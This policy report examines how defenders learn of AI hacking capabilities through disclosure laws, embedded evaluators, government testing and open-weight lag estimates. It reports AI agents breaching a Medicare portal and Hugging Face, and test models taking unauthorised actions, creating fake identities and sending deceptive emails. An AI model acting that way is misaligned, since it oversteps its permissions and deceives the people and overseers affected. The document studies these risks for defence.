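These laws offer limited help to a software maker. They generally don't require a developer to tell the maker about a flaw its model has found, or to give defenders early access to a model. SB 53's public summary can appear on the day of release, which gives defenders no head start. Its penalty is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for developers under the strictest duties. The EU's fines could be much larger. The EU also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

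### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, and a law that makes a company publish something compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that US courts may apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone says. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts use an intermediate test named after the *Central Hudson* case. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial public interest and are not unduly burdensome.

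Companies used to expect courts to review most factual disclosure requirements under *Zauderer*, a lenient test that gave companies little chance of overturning them. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, reasoning that the law did not regulate commercial speech because it made companies give opinions about harmful content.

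The first important AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers post general summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026. On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient one. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending in June.

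Under the reasoning in these cases, some of SB 53's duties would be easier to defend than others. A duty to publish an existing safety framework should be fairly easy to defend, because the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require social media companies to disclose their existing policies. A duty to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary looks more like the children's law, since researchers disagree sharply about those risks and the company has to make a judgement. California can reply that the developer chooses its own methods and need not adopt the state's opinion. Confidential reports to the state would probably be easier to defend than public ones, because they don't make the company tell the public anything.

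### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can reduce the problem of unknown omissions by seeing what a company withholds and telling the public whether it matters. In spring 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

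Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

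METR's reading of an earlier Anthropic report shows what such access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could publish this assessment but not much of the evidence behind it. The public statement was true but uninformative, though a reader who assumed the worst, as in the unravelling argument, would have guessed about right.

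OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

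NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes these terms as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

Funding is another weakness. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until they do, a company can negotiate different terms with each evaluator and could withdraw access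 when the agreement ends.

### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

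The new disclosure laws would probably not have produced an earlier warning. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the reports go to California, not to a foreign government whose system an agent has entered. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents to European authorities. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify the owners of systems their agents breach would have covered the Medicare case, if OpenAI knew of the breach. If OpenAI took weeks to notice it, better monitoring would have helped more than a reporting deadline.

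Models that companies use only internally are even harder for outsiders to track. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's policies, notes that the government's voluntary testing scheme covers models that companies plan to release to outsiders and may miss the rest. A company could therefore use a dangerous model for months without federal officials knowing. The EU's main duties also begin when a provider places a model on the market.

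A model can do damage before its release, as an internal OpenAI model did in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

The America First Policy Institute proposes extending the voluntary scheme to cover internal models, requiring companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report regularly on their best unreleased models. Regular reports would be the easiest to carry out, and California already receives something similar through its summaries of internal risk. The institute would have companies disclose a model whenever it matches or exceeds their previous best on a classified test. Because companies train new versions constantly, that rule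 might produce more notices than officials could use. Agency access would give the government more information, but it would also give spies another place to look for the model.

Employees often know about internal models long before evaluators or officials do, but telling outsiders can put their jobs at risk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI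 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act on it, but the list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

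## What governments learn from testing models, and what they keep secret

Governments produce their own information about AI capabilities by testing models, and they have more control over it than over anything a company or university writes. A government can classify a test report as soon as its staff finish it. The rule against prior restraint doesn't help people who want to read the report, because no outside author is trying to publish it. Freedom-of-information law doesn't help them either, because it exempts properly classified documents. Defenders could learn a lot from these reports, since testers often see a model before its release and with its safeguards removed. The United States and Britain have made different choices about how much to share.

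### What American and British testers publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

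Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have carried out the request. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

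The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023 and publishes more about American ones. On 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the institute published its evaluation of the model's hacking ability, reporting a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of results to promote "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". The institute also sends its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards.

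AISI has also published results that embarrass it. It disclosed that two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. Other testers can use the disclosure to check whether their own networks would let a model do the same.

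### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It covers both repairing software and testing models.

The Treasury had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and any companies willing to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws, check that the flaws are real and decide which patches should come first. This work might reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws left by Project Glasswing. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models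 where appropriate.

Section 3 of the order deals with testing. A developer can take part in three steps:

1. It asks whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, using classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold based on them.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
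3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before everyone else does. If partners were due to get a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might still not have it in May.

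Section 3(c) adds that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute authorising it.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order, though it could continue testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the newspaper's account. The officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, gave the instruction amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work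 that CAISI was already doing, so the instruction may also reflect a dispute over who should run the tests.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had an important role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

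CAISI was soon publishing again. It released an assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026), and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI six days later. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, advice on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. (The newest documents call the centre CAISSI, for "Super Intelligence", because a September order told agencies to stop using the term "AI", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

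Officials do not appear to have announced an end to the pause, but it may have changed less than Budd feared. Every evaluation of an individual model that NIST has listed since the start of 2025 is of a Chinese model. It last listed an evaluation of an American model in late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The instruction therefore interrupted reports on Chinese models for a little over five weeks, but CAISI had already long been silent about most of its tests of American models.

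These reports include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name. The text of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". This could reflect greater caution, but two reports are too few to establish a policy.

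### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that only a select group of companies would know the details.

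The public knows some of the framework's contents because people at the briefings talked to reporters. Axios reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

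Axios adds that "employees" would have limited access in this period, though only the text could confirm whose employees are meant. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would seriously restrict a company that uses its unreleased models for research. It could also mean government staff, since the executive order requires protection against insiders who might steal a model.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. This seems backwards for security, since nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion is easier to understand as industrial policy. It spares American companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders, and Chinese developers would have little reason to submit their models to the NSA anyway. CAISI can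 still test a Chinese model once its weights are public, or even sooner. It published the Kimi K3 assessment four days before the weights came out.

Some developers of open models dislike being excluded because, they told Nolan, customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly objects to the secrecy because smaller and open-source companies mostly had to guess at rules that the largest companies had read.

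In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

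### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

The White House declined to explain its secrecy to Axios, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A detailed report could show attackers which model to use and which kinds of attack it does best. The report could also spoil the tests by letting developers train their models on the questions.

CAISI has evidence that private tests are useful. GLM-5.2's developer claimed that the model's programming ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also keeps its tests of safeguards private.

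Confidentiality may also persuade companies to share more. A developer takes a considerable risk by handing over a model without safeguards, and the risk would be greater if every finding might become public. But the Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers another target.

The main drawback of secrecy is that people outside the process lose a shared set of results for judging how dangerous current models are. Developers publish their own scores, but these are hard to compare. CAISI notes that its scores on one common programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because they set up the test differently. A government tester can run every model in the same way, but a hospital's software supplier can't easily correct for such differences in published scores.

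This secrecy affects allies too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. Britain is better placed than most because AISI runs its own tests. A country without such an institute depends on what the American and British governments and the developers choose to tell it.

### An exploit, a score and a threshold

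These arguments are stronger for some kinds of results than for others. Suppose government testers get a model to write a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to break into a system, for software that runs in thousands of hospitals. If the testers publish it before a patch exists, criminals who couldn't have written it themselves can use it. Hospitals gain little, because they usually can't repair a supplier's code themselves. The testers should keep the exploit secret from the public, as CAISI already does. Its reports describe how powerful an exploit a model can build but leave out the code.

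But the software's maker needs the details immediately. The NSA may be tempted to withhold them, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones and could use the flaw itself. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret, but the executive order does not specify whether that procedure covers flaws found in these tests. A clearinghouse that reliably reported these flaws to software makers would help hospitals more than any public report.

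An aggregate score is much safer to publish. CAISI's July report shows that Mythos Preview reached 57.2 per cent of the possible milestones on a public test of exploit-writing, compared with 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. An attacker learns that Mythos Preview is the best of the three, but Anthropic had been advertising the model's skill since April. The scores also give the supplier an independent measure of the gap between the models, so it can judge how quickly it will need to issue patches once the weaker ones catch up.

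Keeping a score secret makes more sense when only the developer and the government know the model exists, because spies could learn from the score that there is something worth stealing. Even then, the government could publish the score when the developer announces the model, since keeping it secret after that would add little protection.

The threshold for a covered frontier model is the hardest case. If officials announced that a model is covered once it completes 60 of 100 secret tasks, a developer that wanted to avoid review could try to train its model to complete 59. A foreign government would also learn what level of skill worries the NSA. But a secret threshold makes it difficult for a small developer to tell whether its model is close to it. It also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials apply the same standard to companies the president likes and dislikes.

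Keeping the threshold secret also protects less against gaming than it seems to. A large developer that asks about several models gets a yes or no each time and can gradually work out roughly where the threshold is, while a small company that never submits a model gets no such information.

Officials could publish a description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help, and keep the actual tasks classified. Developers would then know the standard but not the tasks used to test it. This would not prevent all gaming of the tests, but the developers most able to game them already have the most information. The rest of the framework, including how officials choose partners and who may see a submitted model, contains no test questions, so the case for keeping it secret is weak.

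### How voluntary the system is

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". Conner cites the export order against Anthropic, which came ten days after the executive order, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks developers now need the government's approval in practice.

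Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning critic of the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary approval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's publication that the administration seemed to be creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

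Conner overstates the conflict when he calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That clause is only a disclaimer that section 3 of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce relied on one of those laws, properly or not, within a fortnight of the order. The disclaimer was therefore not a promise to leave unreleased or newly released models alone.

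Developers also have reasons to cooperate besides threats. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing two years before the order, and a developer gains from finding a dangerous gap before its customers do. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework. Because they did, nobody yet knows what would happen to a large developer that refused.

"Voluntary" accurately describes the law and the position of a small or open-weight developer that the government has not asked for anything, but not the position of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have seen how quickly Commerce can shut off a model and can't be sure they could safely refuse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the order builds much of what a mandatory system would need, above all a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

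A formal licensing system would restrict developers more openly, but it would also give them rights they lack now. An agency that refused a licence would normally have to give reasons, and the developer could challenge them in court. When a company agrees to an informal request, there is usually no decision to challenge, and under section 5 the order gives nobody any right enforceable against the government. Conner wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

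## Monitoring public models and preparing before a capability spreads

Most defenders have no early access to Anthropic's models and have not seen the White House framework. But they can read what developers, researchers and government testers publish, and often work out from it what attackers will soon be able to do. The warning helps only if it comes early enough for defenders to act on it in time.

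### What anyone can watch

The release of a new open-weight model is the most direct public warning that a capability is spreading, because attackers can download the model like anyone else. Developers sometimes offer the model as a hosted service first, which gives defenders a little notice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

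*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models by their scores on a general benchmark index. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high to the publication of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a Claude model had reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. A defender who watched only American releases would therefore be about three months out of date on what attackers can download.

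Papers show which methods work, so a defender can sometimes learn of an attack technique before anyone has built a tool around it. Incident reports come later but show what attackers have done. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, other companies knew that an AI agent could get into a real company's systems, not only a test network.

Defenders can check some public evidence of AI capabilities for themselves. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes, and researchers compete to factor a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 with an AI coding agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. Anyone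 can check these results by multiplying the factors. Weis said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips. A company that still uses such keys could learn from this, without a private briefing, that it should replace them.

### How testers estimate the lag

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. It kept one private and took another from a set of tasks that few outsiders have seen, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on the answers to those two.

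CAISI combined the scores with a method from school testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

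The gap was much wider in some subjects than in others. DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent of the problems on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100 per cent. But on 285 hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated its score at 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. Overall, DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months. A defender who relied on DeepSeek's report would have overestimated what attackers could get for free.

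To assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI estimated hacking ability separately from general ability. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of the same hacking puzzles. Its general ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model refused most openly malicious questions, but it did not refuse any of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an exploit step by step.

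The British institute AISI tests models on short tasks and on simulated corporate networks. The short tasks range from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on one of the networks, The Last Ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Opus 4.5 had. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

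The next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, did better still. In December, AISI reported that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on new, harder networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

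Independent researchers get similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks.

| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
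| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

These evaluations often come too late to warn anyone about the open model itself. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the weights. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro five weeks after that model's weights came out. Tests of closed models give much more warning. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. A defender who read about its hacking ability then and knew the usual lag could have expected a free equivalent between October and January, and one arrived on 4 November.

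AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of freely available models has risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

### What monitoring misses

Public tests cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that a developer may have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased model. A spy agency that has stolen a model will also not submit it for public testing.

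Trend lines also miss sudden jumps. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had measured. A defender who had extended the trend in March would have expected less. Outsiders disagreed about Mythos Preview even after its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which had similar scores and launched without catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe was weak reassurance, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, behind safeguards that nobody can enforce on an open-weight model.

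A score measured at release can also become outdated, because users can retrain an open-weight model or write better tools for it. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals removed, and AISI thinks its own methods slightly underestimate what open models can do. Tests on the simulated networks, by contrast, overestimate what models can do, because the networks have no staff trying to stop the attack and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

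Developers' statements about safety need checking too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Nobody outside the company could check this until the weights came out. Moonshot's claim could still be true despite AISI's later result, because attacking a network takes more than writing exploits. But defenders would have been wrong to relax because of the announcement.

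Defenders have far less evidence to monitor for biological threats. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases this idea on the difference between following the most advanced AI and keeping one fixed ability from criminals. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a fixed ability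 from criminals, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

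Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can get better at forecasting it so that preparation starts earlier. Against cyberattacks, she suggests training for infrastructure operators, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from large attacks. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broad vaccines and antivirals. She is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

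*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find protective measures. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to change how capabilities are developed or how they spread. Adaptation takes both as given and reduces the damage that follows. The paper compares this to building flood defences instead of cutting carbon emissions, though a society can do both.

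They group adaptive measures by the stage at which each one works:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. Against attacks on infrastructure, countries could agree to prosecute each other's fugitives, and operators could get better at detecting intruders.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. Operators could use AI to protect their networks and share information about threats.
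- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. A power company could keep spare equipment and have a plan for rapid repairs.

The framework is useful because defenders can often introduce a remedy before a full defence is ready. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that nobody can patch, but it can practise working from paper records next month. Bernardi and colleagues do not rank the measures or estimate their costs, so a government would still have to decide which to fund.

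### How much time defenders have

A simple subtraction shows whether a buffer is long enough:

slack = diffusion lag − time until defenders learn − time to put defences in place

All three start when the first model with the capability appears. Positive slack is time to spare, and negative slack is how long attackers could have the capability before the defence is ready.

Suppose a new model can find a software flaw, and an open-weight model with the same skill follows five months later, as happened with Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro. The software's maker and its customers need three months to write, test and install a patch. If the model's developer tells the maker about the flaw on the first day, the slack is 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 months.

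For a biological example, suppose a government wants every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, and needs three years to pass a law, build the system and check that suppliers comply. Suppose also that the lag is one year. Both figures are guesses for illustration.

| When defenders learn | Software flaw (lag 5 months, defence 3) | Biological safeguard (lag 12 months, defence 36) |
|---|---|---|
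| Two years before the first capable model, from a forecast | No known flaw to patch yet | 0 |
| The day the first model appears | +2 months | −24 months |
| One month later, from a public report | +1 month | −25 months |
| Four months later | −2 months | −28 months |
| One month after the open-weight model appears | −4 months | −37 months |

A few months' difference in the warning determines whether the software maker can patch in time, but it hardly matters to the health ministry, whose three years of work can't fit into a one-year lag. The ministry has to rely on a forecast and start work two years before the first capable model exists. Toner believed that this starting point had already passed for known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them.

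Defenders who wait until testers have examined the open model, as in the last row, face a further problem because a longer lag would not shorten their exposure. They learn of the capability a month after the lag ends. If a government doubled the lag to ten months, they would start preparing five months later and still be exposed for four months.

An attack can still fail when slack is negative. A person with instructions for making a pathogen, for example, also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A late defence is still useful because it protects everyone from the day it starts to work.

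### Defence times in practice

The assumption that patching takes three months was too optimistic for much of the open-source software in Project Glasswing. Most of the flaws reported by late May still had no known patch in early November, more than five months later. The slack for the unpatched flaws was therefore negative, even though the maintainers had private warnings.

Customers also have to install the patch, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. CAISI's test on browser flaws resembles this situation because it gives the model both the flawed software and the patch, and Kimi K3 made some progress on it. A company that hasn't installed a published patch therefore has no five-month buffer against what open models can already do.

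Defenders can save time by testing patches less, but this can lead to outages. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage interrupted email and workplace software around the world, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide halt to American air traffic in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that companies were racing to patch flaws found with AI, and that this can itself cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

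Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted in the article, said companies now install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing.

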